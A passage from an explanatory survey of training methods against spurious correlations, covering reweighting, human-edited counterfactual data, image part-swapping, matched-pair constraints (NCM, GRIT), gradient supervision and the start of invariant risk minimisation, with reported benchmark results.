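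Reweighting reduces precision, because the average then depends mostly on a few heavily weighted examples. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision, usually calculated from the weights $u_i$ as $(\sum u_i)^2 / \sum u_i^2$. If colour agrees with the label in a fraction $a$ of the images, the effective sample size is $4a(1 - a)$ times the original number of images.

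| Agreement of colour and label | Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 85% | 0.59 | 3.3 | 51% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.53 | 10 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 4% |

If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 100% of the training examples, reweighting fails because there are no disagreeing examples to upweight. Makar and colleagues therefore assume *overlap*, meaning that every combination of label and spurious feature that would occur if the two were independent also occurs in the training distribution. Balancing the data by discarding examples also requires overlap and wastes more data, since at 90% agreement a balanced subset keeps only 20% of the images.

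With overlap and unlimited data, reweighting is enough to make the best predictor counterfactually invariant in the tasks that Makar and colleagues consider. In these tasks, the label causes the input, but only through a part of the input that Z does not affect and that some function can recover exactly from the whole. They prove that the best predictor on the reweighted distribution uses only this part.

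When data is limited, they combine the weights with an MMD penalty to reduce the variance. One of their tests used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the nuisance. They left out many healthy women, so that 90% of the women in the training set had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They measured how often a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing would score 0.5. On test data where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, ordinary training scored 0.62, reweighting 0.69, and reweighting with the penalty 0.75. The gain from reweighting alone is uncertain, because they ran each method only five times and the standard error for ordinary training was 0.066.

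Reweighting also does little for a network that memorises its training set. In Waterbirds, the formula gives each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land a weight of about 15. But the ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues already classified nearly all of these images correctly, and multiplying a loss close to zero by 15 leaves it close to zero. The weights can matter only if something else, such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters, keeps the network from fitting every example.

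### Estimating the distribution after an intervention

When a nuisance takes too many values for a frequency table, as an entire background does, a second network that predicts the label from the nuisance can be used to estimate the weights, because each weight also equals P(y)/P(y | z). *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduces NuRD, a training method that first estimates a *nuisance-randomised* distribution, in which nuisance and label are independent, and then trains the final predictor on that estimate. NuRD chooses its settings on held-out training data, so it needs no examples from the new distribution. The experiments, which include ColoredMNIST, Waterbirds and chest X-rays, compare it only with ERM, on the grounds that rival methods need several environments or a nuisance with few values.

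In *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to inference between sentences. They worry that the first sentence of a pair, the premise, influences the pair's label. They therefore target the distribution that would result from intervening on the label, so that each premise gets each of the three labels with equal probability and the second sentence then arises by the same mechanism as before. Reweighting would require the probability of each label for each premise, which is hard to estimate when most premises occur only a few times. One of their two methods instead trains a language model to write a second sentence for any premise and label. The other reaches the same goal through a penalty on how the network represents the premise.

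Both methods assume *ignorability*, meaning that no unrecorded variable influences both the label and the second sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' habits could violate this assumption, since the datasets don't record who wrote each example.

The gains were small. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained on the original pairs plus two generated pairs for each. With either method, it scored 32.2% on ANLI, a test set built to be difficult for such models, compared with 31.3% without generated pairs. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. The gains may be small partly because the intervention preserves the mechanism that produces the second sentence, including workers' habit of using negation words in contradictions.

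The methods looked better on image captions, where they were meant to stop a network from, for example, mentioning a toilet in every bathroom. The share of captions that named an absent object fell only from 7.3% to about 7%. But when people chose the best of four captions, the two new methods together accounted for 63% of their choices, and ordinary training on the original data accounted for 17%.

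### Human edits

Reweighting can't remove a correlation with something nobody recorded. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided this limitation by paying crowd workers to edit text. Workers revised each film review so that the opposite verdict applied, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. For example, one worker reversed a complaint about "one of the worst ever scenes" by changing "worst" to "wildest" and raising the rating from 3 to 8 stars. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes, and the whole study, which also covered natural language inference data, cost $10,778.

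Adding the revised reviews to the originals breaks many correlations at once. Any word the editors leave unchanged appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer predicts either label. A linear classifier trained only on original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Training on the combined data removed both words' influence, even though nobody had identified genre as a spurious feature.

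Such a linear classifier, trained on 1,707 original reviews, correctly classified 80% of original test reviews but only 51% of revised ones. BERT, which had been pretrained on far more text, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews. The table gives its accuracy after training on 3,400 reviews of either composition.

| BERT's training reviews | Original film reviews | Revised film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
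|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| Half original, half revised | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The last three columns are the most informative because they show results on unedited texts. Four other kinds of model also did better on those texts when trained with revised reviews, with one small exception.

For natural language inference, the workers edited pairs from SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI. When BERT was trained on 8,300 pairs, its accuracy on pairs with a revised premise was 64.6% if the training set included revised pairs and 44.6% if it did not. On original pairs, its accuracy was 73.5% with revised pairs in the training set and 77.8% without them. However, the revised test pairs came from the same editing process as the revised training pairs, so these results are weak evidence of how BERT would perform on new distributions.

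### Core features that the editors miss

In later tests on inference data from other sources, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that the edited SNLI pairs led to no better generalisation than the same dataset without edits, according to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021). Joshi and He also cite mixed results for question answering, where edits helped only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and another group found that the two cost about the same.

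Their explanation is that editing also breaks the correlation between the label and any core feature the editor leaves alone. Suppose that "two children are eating" follows from a premise, and an editor makes it contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking". "Two" now appears once with each label. A network trained on such pairs learns to compare the verbs and ignore the numbers, although changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction.

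Joshi and He analyse this with a linear model, in which an edit changes a feature to its typical value for the opposite label. Suppose there are four core features, each ±0.5 plus noise, and one spurious feature, which is ±1 plus noise. All the noise has variance 1, so the spurious feature is as informative as the four core features together. The last column gives the mean squared distance from the ideal predictor on data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

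| Training data | Weight on first core feature | Weight on each other core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits to first core feature added | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Edits to all four core features added | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Editing all four core features produces the ideal predictor. If only one is edited, the model learns to ignore the other three along with the spurious feature, and it performs worse than a model trained without edits.

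Real edits are similarly incomplete. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, the places the workers changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting a phrase or changing a negation, and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentences with one type at a time. The model trained on insertions scored 79% on new insertions and 55% on changed negations, while the model trained on unedited data scored 75% and 69%. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit.

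More data and better models reduced the benefit. Edited SNLI data helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full edited set, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, compared with 59.7% with unedited data. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. Today's language models are trained on far more text than either, so these experiments give little reason to expect them to benefit from this kind of editing.

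The edits also strengthened a known spurious correlation. Workers often created contradictions by inserting a negation, so contradictions made up an even larger share of the sentences with negation words. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) later tried to repair the method by using a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, with more varied wording. In some settings, sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on human edits. However, a looser rewrite may change other things along with the review's verdict, which makes the original and the rewrite less like a counterfactual pair.

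In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the human edits but changed how the network is trained. They call the network's neglect of unedited core features *myopia*. To counter it, they treat the original and edited data as two environments and look for features that predict the label in both. They also constrain the network to represent spurious features similarly within each pair. The method improved accuracy on new distributions by 1.0% to 5.9%. Edits have helped more with sentiment than with inference, and Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a review has relatively few core features, so its editors change most of them.

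### Edits that change only the nuisance

An editor can also change the nuisance and keep the label. This produces pairs of texts for which a counterfactually invariant predictor must give the same output. But the editor has to know what the text would have been if the nuisance had been different, and *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that a sensible guess is not enough.

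In their example, a network should predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of the reviewer's opinion of the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, writing positively about products they like and negatively about those they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about those they like. If half of all reviewers like the product, a positive review has a 90% chance of coming from a straightforward reviewer who likes it and a 10% chance of coming from a sarcastic reviewer who dislikes it. If their opinions were reversed, the straightforward reviewer would have written a negative review and the sarcastic reviewer a neutral one.

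An editor who assumes the likelier case adds only the negative version, so nothing requires the network to treat the neutral version the same way. In this small example, also editing a neutral review could close the gap, because its author must be a sarcastic admirer. But Mouli and colleagues prove that even if the editor revises every possible input, guessing the most likely context never constrains the network more than counterfactual invariance does, and in general constrains it less. Their proof includes a linear model in which a counterfactually invariant predictor must be constant, while one that satisfies all the guessed edits can give two different outputs.

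Two proposed methods are to sample the context according to its probability and to give human editors all the likely contexts. Both require someone to know, at least roughly, how probable each context is.

### Swapping shape, texture and background

For images, a program can make the edits. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, split an image generator into three networks. One produces a mask m with the object's shape, one a texture f for the object, and one a background b. A fixed rule combines them pixel by pixel:

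$$x = m \odot f + (1-m) \odot b$$

The image shows the texture where the mask is 1 and the background where it is 0. During training, all three networks receive the same class, and their combined image has to resemble the output of an ordinary generator for that class. Afterwards, each network receives its own random class, so the image might show an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry against a diving scene. A classifier then learns to predict the class that determined the shape.

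In the composed images, texture and background carry no information about the class. Reweighting has the same aim, but it relies on the overlap assumption, which requires the original data to contain unusual combinations of class, texture and background. Composing images relies instead on the rule used to combine them.

Sauer and Geiger tested this on handwritten digits. In the training set, the textures of the strokes and the background both depended on the digit, while in the test set they were random. Ordinary training reached 10.1% test accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits. Adding counterfactual images, which were generated with swapped parts, raised accuracy to 85.7%. Adding generated images without swapped parts gave only 10.4%, so the improvement came from the swapping rather than the number of images.

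Photographs were harder. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Sauer and Geiger compared accuracy on objects pasted onto a background typical of their class with accuracy on objects pasted onto a random one. Their method narrowed the gap from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on typical backgrounds, from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%. They attribute part of the remaining gap to differences between generated and real images. The method also relies on a clear division between object and background, which many medical images lack.

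In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) edited real photographs instead, using boxes or outlines that people had drawn around the objects. In one kind of edit, they removed the object, filled the hole, and trained the network not to give the original label. In the other, they kept the object and its label but replaced the background, for instance with noise or shuffled pixels.

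They tested a network on Waterbirds images in which every bird appears on the wrong background:

| Edits added to the training data | Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds | Accuracy on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 98.4% |
| Bird removed, hole filled by a generative model | 85.6% | 95.2% |
| Bird removed, hole filled with shuffled pixels | 71.7% | 98.1% |
| Background replaced with noise | 80.7% | 98.4% |
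| Generative filling and noise backgrounds together | 89.6% | 94.8% |

Whether removing the bird helped or hurt thus depended on how Chang and colleagues filled the hole. They found that natural-looking fillings usually worked best, probably because a patch of shuffled pixels is itself an easy cue. The network can learn that the patch means "no bird here" without learning anything about backgrounds.

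The edits made little difference on a less artificial problem, recognising animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, including cameras at locations absent from training. At the new locations, the score (again a ranking measure on which guessing gives 50%) was 70.2% without edits and at most 71.9% with any single edit. Runs varied by one to three points, so the difference could be chance. The generative model that filled the holes had not been trained on these pictures, which may have made its fillings less natural.

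### Edits found by the classifier

All of these edits depend on a person or a program that can separate the core features from the rest. Another approach starts from a trained classifier and searches for a change to the image that would alter its answer. The result is usually called a *counterfactual explanation*. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) proposes this for datasets with several unidentified spurious features and no auxiliary labels for calculating weights. If the search changes the object itself, the classifier was relying on a core feature. A change to something irrelevant exposes a spurious feature, and the edited image can also be used to train the classifier not to rely on it.

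Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, trained on such images without sorting them. They first trained a classifier in the ordinary way. For each image x, they then picked a target class ỹ at random and searched for an edited image x′ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\ell(x',\tilde{y}) - \tau\,\hat{q}(x',\tilde{y}) + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_0$$

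The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the first classifier's prediction towards the target class. The third favours images that are plausible for that class under q̂, an estimate of their distribution, and the last limits how many pixels change. A second network then learned from the edited images alone, labelled with the target class even where that was wrong.

Because the targets are random, neither the bird nor the background in the original image predicts the new label, and only the edits connect image and label. Even so, the second network classified unedited Waterbirds images with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 65.0%. Similar edits without the plausibility term gave between 57% and 63%, so plausibility seems to matter in this experiment.

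The reason the method works is less clear. The first classifier relied on backgrounds, so one would expect the edits that change its answer to alter backgrounds. Sadiku and colleagues show maps in which the second network responds more to the bird, but they leave a theoretical explanation to future work. Memorisation may be part of the explanation. The ordinary network was 99.9% accurate on the worst group of its training images, while the second network, which never saw those images unedited, scored 78% on them, close to its test result. On a second dataset, of large and small dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, the method's average accuracy was again slightly below that of ordinary training. Sadiku and colleagues claim a better worst-group result than ordinary training only for Waterbirds.

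## Requiring equal predictions on matched pairs

When edited examples serve only as extra training data, as in the last section, training ignores which example came from which. A network can fit a picture of a gull over water and the same gull over land as two unrelated images, for instance by memorising both. But anyone who has such a pair knows something more general, namely that this change of background should not affect the answer. One way to use that knowledge is to minimise the ordinary training loss over only those predictors h that give both members of every pair the same output:

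$$\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_j)=h(x_j')\ \text{ for every pair } j$$

The pairs need no labels, and there can be far fewer of them than training examples.

*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues) develops this idea into a method called Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM). *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) revises the method and adds a new analysis and further experiments.

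### Each pair removes a direction

Both versions start from a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of d numbers, its features. This network stays fixed, and training only fits a linear classifier on top, with weights θ and score θᵀx, where x now stands for the features. If δ = x − x′ is the difference between the two members of a pair, equal scores mean that

$$\theta^\top\delta=0$$

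The weights must therefore be perpendicular to δ, and the score cannot change when an image moves in that direction.

Suppose there are only two features, a core feature c and a spurious feature s, and the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In training, c equals y plus noise of variance 1, and s equals y plus noise of variance 0.25, so s is the better predictor. In the test environment, s equals −y plus noise of the same variance. ERM with the logistic loss learns a score proportional to c + 4s, whose sign matches the label 98.7% of the time in training and 9.0% of the time in the test environment.

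Now suppose someone takes an image with s = 1 and makes a version with s = −1 and the same c. The two differ by δ = (0, 2), so requiring equal predictions on them means 2θ_s = 0, and the classifier can use only c. Its accuracy is 84.1% in both environments.

Suppose instead that the edit also changed the core feature slightly, so that δ = (−0.2, 2). The constraint becomes −0.2θ_c + 2θ_s = 0, so the score is proportional to c + 0.1s. The classifier still relies on s a little, which lowers its accuracy in the test environment by 2.5 percentage points.

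In this example, a slightly wrong pair does little harm on its own, but imposing its constraint along with the exact pair's forces both weights to zero, so the classifier can only guess.

| Constraint | Score | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | c + 4s | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Exact pair | c | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Slightly wrong pair | c + 0.1s | 86.4% | 81.6% |
| Both pairs | 0 | 50% | 50% |
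| Main direction of both pairs | c + 0.05s | 85.3% | 82.9% |

### Keeping only the main directions

The same thing happens with more features. Small errors point in many directions, so the differences between d noisy pairs will usually span the whole feature space, and only zero weights are perpendicular to all of them.

The last row of the table shows how NCM avoids this. NCM puts the differences in the columns of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, …, ordered by how much the differences vary along them, as measured by the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. NCM then requires θᵀq = 0 only for the first r directions.

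In the example, the singular values are 2.83 and 0.14. The first direction is almost exactly that of s, and the second reflects the disagreement between the two pairs. With r = 1, the classifier ignores the first direction but can still use the second. Changes of background should move the features repeatedly in the same few directions, while accidental errors should scatter across many directions. If the errors are systematic, the method cannot separate them from changes of background. If every pasted bird came out slightly larger than the original, the method would treat size as part of the nuisance.

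In practice, one can remove the r directions from every image's features and then train as usual. This makes it easy to combine the pairs with other training methods.

### The error bound

Bai and colleagues bound the error on a new distribution by the training error plus a term for how badly the removed directions match the true spurious ones. Let m be the number of spurious dimensions, and let s now stand for the smaller of r and m. For the logistic loss,

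$$R_{\text{test}}(\theta)\le R_{\text{train}}(\theta)+\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt{\lambda_1 a^2+\lambda_{s+1}}$$

The numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how far the new distribution moves images along each spurious direction. The misalignment a is 0 if the first s directions from the pairs span the same space as the first s true ones, and at most 1. If the errors in the pair differences form a matrix ε that is small enough, then

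$$a\le\frac{2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}{\sigma_s-\sigma_{s+1}}$$

where the singular values are those of the error-free differences. For squared error, the bound is looser, with twice the training error plus twice the square of the misalignment term.

If r is too small, λ_{s+1} is above zero and the classifier can still use a spurious direction that the new distribution may change. *GRIT* proves that for any fixed classifier that uses such a direction, some new distribution makes it misclassify almost every example. If r is too large, the misalignment term gets no worse, but the training error can rise because the classifier loses core features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as r increased, and accuracy on data resembling the training set began to drop at around r = 128.

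With exact pairs, ε is zero. If at least m pairs have linearly independent differences, and r is at least m, the misalignment term vanishes and the test error equals the training error. Each independent pair removes one spurious dimension, and more pairs showing the same change remove no others. In a simulation with 100 features and 20 spurious dimensions, 20 exact pairs were enough.

These guarantees rest on two main assumptions. First, the score is linear in the features, and the spurious variation fills a linear subspace of the feature space. Second, the new distribution differs from the training distribution only in variables that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly. Any test image then has a counterpart from the training distribution with the same label. Switching to a new X-ray machine could satisfy the second assumption, but moving to a hospital with older patients would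 not if age affects the disease.

The analysis in *GRIT* relaxes the second assumption by also allowing core features to become more or less common, as long as they predict the label in the same way. This adds a term to the bound for the change in their frequency.

Under the original assumptions, ignoring the spurious features also gives the lowest worst-case loss, provided that new environments can set those features to any value. This doesn't contradict the counterexample of Veitch and colleagues, in which a predictor did better by using the word "terrifying", because only favourable horror reviews could contain the word in that example. If an environment could insert it into any review, the word would no longer be a useful clue.

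### Removing directions or penalising differences

A more common way to use matched pairs is to penalise differences in score instead of forbidding them, by adding

$$\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\theta^\top\delta_j)^2$$

to the training loss, where k is the number of pairs and λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalises each direction in proportion to how much the pairs vary along it, including directions in which they vary only through error. A strong penalty therefore also suppresses core features, and a weak one leaves some reliance on spurious features. Collecting more pairs does not remove this tradeoff, because the average size of the errors stays the same.

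Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches on digits with two colour cues, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time in training and always disagreed at test. They knew the two spurious directions exactly and added random errors to the pair differences. With 64 pairs, the penalty reached 63.8% test accuracy and removing two directions reached 60.5%. With 4,096 pairs, the penalty reached 71.4% and removal reached 80.0%, close to the 80.3% scored by a classifier that ignored the true spurious directions.

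The score also depended on how strongly the pairs changed each cue. With 256 pairs and equally strong changes to both cues, removal scored 75.9%. When the pairs changed the second cue only an eighth as much, it scored 3.4%, because the errors hid the weaker direction. This agrees with the error bound in *GRIT*, which depends on the noise relative to the weakest spurious direction in the pairs. For a fixed level of noise, the bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs.

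### Results on images

The main experiments with NCM used features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images and released in 2021. The pairs were 256 digits shown in both colours for ColoredMNIST and 240 birds pasted onto both kinds of background for Waterbirds. Bai and colleagues also tried pairing images at random and pairing nearest neighbours, which are images that merely resemble each other. A third dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the test uses a style absent from training.

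| Pairs used by NCM | ColoredMNIST, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | PACS, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 9.3% | 78.1% | 93.7% |
| Random | 17.6% | 26.9% | 65.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.9% | 52.1% | 95.3% |
| Same object, nuisance changed | 69.3% | 81.2% | not tested |

NCM's settings were chosen on data that resembled the training data. On ColoredMNIST, NCM came within four points of the 73.0% that ERM reached when it could not use colour. But LISA, which trains on mixtures of examples and needs no matched pairs, also scored 69.3%. On Waterbirds, NCM beat ERM by only three points.

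Bad pairs hurt far more than good pairs helped. Two random images usually differ in core features as well as spurious ones, so the constraint removes information that the classifier needs. Nearest-neighbour pairs on Waterbirds presumably often showed different birds. But on PACS they improved slightly on ERM, so choosing pairs by similarity can work well enough on some datasets. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset may not know whether it will work on theirs.

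The method also needed many more pairs than the theory suggests for exact pairs. ColoredMNIST has a single nuisance with two values, yet 32 pairs were too few and 128 worked well. One likely reason is that recolouring a digit does not change CLIP's features in exactly the same way for every image.

In the later experiments for *GRIT*, removing directions improved all eight training methods tested, on both datasets. It raised ERM's accuracy on ColoredMNIST from 17.0% to 67.9%, compared with 57.2% for the penalty, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 52.7% to 70.1%, compared with 66.8% for the penalty. These experiments also used CLIP features, but ERM's starting point on Waterbirds was 25 points lower than in the table above, so the size of the gain depends on the training set-up. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, reached 79.8% on Waterbirds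 without any pairs and 81.9% with them. It requires a background label for every training image, and in this case those labels helped more than 240 pairs did.

### When there is more than one nuisance

The coverage problem is easiest to see on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to recognise the type of car, and both the background and the second object agree with the label 95% of the time in training. Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs and varied what the pairs changed:

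| What the pairs changed | Accuracy with unusual background | Accuracy with unusual object | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| Background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| Object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| Half background, half object | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Training on pairs that differed only in background made the classifier much better on unusual backgrounds but worse on unusual objects. A classifier trained to ignore one spurious feature can come to rely more on another.

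These figures also depended on how the experimenters chose the method's settings. They used the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires labels for both nuisances. When they instead chose settings by validation accuracy with each group weighted by its frequency in the training data, the mixed pairs reached only 51.7% on the worst group, against 49.3% for background pairs. This change hurt the penalty more. In 12 of 15 cases the new criterion selected the weakest penalty available, because relying on spurious features raises accuracy on data where those features still predict the label.

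### Beyond linear classifiers

The constraint can also be applied to a network that learns its own features, but without the guarantees. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, while penalizing the distance between the representations of each pair's two members just before the final layer. With the same 240 Waterbirds pairs, worst-group accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 76.7% for ERM. Upweighting the rare groups raised these figures to 90.0% and 85.6%. All four figures are optimistic because each is the method's best result over 300 passes through the data.

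Another test used rotated digits. Each pair showed the same digit upright and turned by 45 degrees, and the test digits were turned by 90 degrees. Accuracy was 83.3% with the pairs and 60.5% with ERM. The pairs helped with a larger rotation than any they contained, but accuracy was still far below the 99% or more that both methods reached on familiar angles.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs to correct the direction of each training step. It proves that, for a convex loss, these corrections steadily move the parameters towards a region where the invariance holds. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, the proof applies at most close to a local minimum. In the experiments, 124 pairs were enough to recover robust features. Training took about three times as much computation as ERM, but using fewer pairs per step could halve the computation with little loss of accuracy.

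### Pairs whose label should change

All these methods use pairs that should receive the same prediction. In the data that Kaushik and colleagues collected, a film review and its revision should receive opposite predictions, because the revision reverses the verdict. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, proposed a way to use such pairs as more than extra training data.

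Their method, gradient supervision, concerns the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Suppose x represents a negative review and x′ its positive revision, both as vectors from a pretrained text encoder. The edit shows which change should turn a negative prediction into a positive one, so the gradient g at x should point along x′ − x. The extra loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

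$$\mathcal{L}_{GS}=1-\frac{g\cdot(x'-x)}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

This loss is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Training adds a multiple of it to the ordinary loss, which requires two more backward passes per batch.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is θ. A matched pair with equal labels makes θ perpendicular to the difference between its two inputs, while a pair with opposite labels pulls θ parallel to that difference. In the two-feature example, an exact pair of either kind leads to the same classifier, which uses only c. With 500 features, a pair with equal labels rules out one direction and leaves 499, while perfect alignment with a single pair with opposite labels rules out all but one.

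Gradient supervision therefore depends on which features the editor happened to change. The loss pushes the gradient towards zero on any core feature the edit left unchanged, so it could reinforce the weakness that Joshi and He found in edited data. A nonlinear network can partly avoid this problem because its gradient can differ between examples.

In the experiments, gradient supervision usually brought a small gain over using the same edits as ordinary training data:

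| Training | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 55.3% | 78.6% | 61.0% | 82.8% | 46.0% |
| Edits added | 88.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 87.4% | 42.4% |
| Edits and gradient supervision | 91.2% | 81.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| Edits and random pairings | 52.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 57.4% | 45.7% |

The last row is a control in which Teney and colleagues aligned the gradient with the difference between unrelated examples. For sentiment, this reduced accuracy to near chance in most cases, so the gain there depends on the right pairings. The evidence from MNLI is much weaker. Random pairings recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the edits, and the correct pairings beat training on the original data by less than one point.

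The method also helped a network that lists the objects in photographs rely less on which objects usually appear together, such as a surfboard and a person. On images whose combination of objects never appeared in training, average precision rose from 56.0% to 57.7%. Results on questions about images were mixed. The text models were small and trained on little data, and Teney and colleagues left tests on large language models to future work.

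### Where pairs come from

Some pairs can be made knowing only that two measurements are of the same thing, such as X-rays of the same patient from two machines. But if the patient's condition changes between the scans, training on the pairs will also make the classifier ignore signs of disease. The pairs also show only how those two machines differ, and a third may differ in some other way.

An expert who can name the nuisance can create pairs, for instance by erasing a hospital's marker from an X-ray. Sometimes the same information yields both pairs with equal labels and pairs with different labels, as object outlines did for Chang and colleagues. Mouli and colleagues showed that naming the nuisance may not be enough for text.

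Bai and colleagues rank such situations by how much someone knows about the nuisance, and regard the task as infeasible if nobody knows anything. The two-feature example shows why. The features c and s could swap roles without changing the training data. Any classifier trained on that data would also stay the same, even though it would now need to rely on the other feature.

Newer tools can reduce how much a person has to know in advance. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) presents DiDAE, which ranks visual features by their influence on a classifier without being told which ones to check. For a classifier of freight cars, the top three were a feature labelled "bin", railway tracks and graffiti. Researchers already knew about the graffiti but not about the tracks, and the classifier did label pictures of empty track as freight cars.

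But the ranking alone does not separate core features from spurious ones. The "bin" feature ranked first, and it is evidence of a freight car. The repair step acts only on features labelled as spurious, so someone still has to judge that graffiti is irrelevant, though it is easier to recognise an irrelevant feature on a list than to think of it beforehand. The repair raised average accuracy across groups from 57% to 64% on one dataset and from 96.4% to 97.2% on the freight cars.

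## Penalising what varies between environments

To make matched pairs, someone has to produce a change that should not affect the answer. To use several environments, a developer only has to record which hospital or website each example came from. A feature whose relation to the label differs between these sources is then suspect, even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. Developers often throw this information away. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the dataset's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

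### Invariant prediction

A causal model usually keeps predicting well when someone intervenes on the variables it uses. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use this property to look for the causal model. They collect all the models whose predictive accuracy stays the same across environments, and with high probability the causal model is one of them.

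Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the label:

$$X_1 := \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y := X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 := Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictors of Y are then:

| Features used | Environment with σ² = 10 | Environment with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
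| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the predictor that uses just the cause is the same in both environments. ERM on the pooled data would rely almost entirely on X₂, so its error would be very large in an environment where someone had set X₂ to a million.

The original method searches for a subset of variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. It fails in this example because the errors of the correct predictor have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It is also unsuitable for images, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable and a single pixel is not a meaningful cause.

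### The IRM objective on ColoredMNIST

Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed instead, lets a network construct its own variables. It looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features, on which one classifier w is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every environment } e$$

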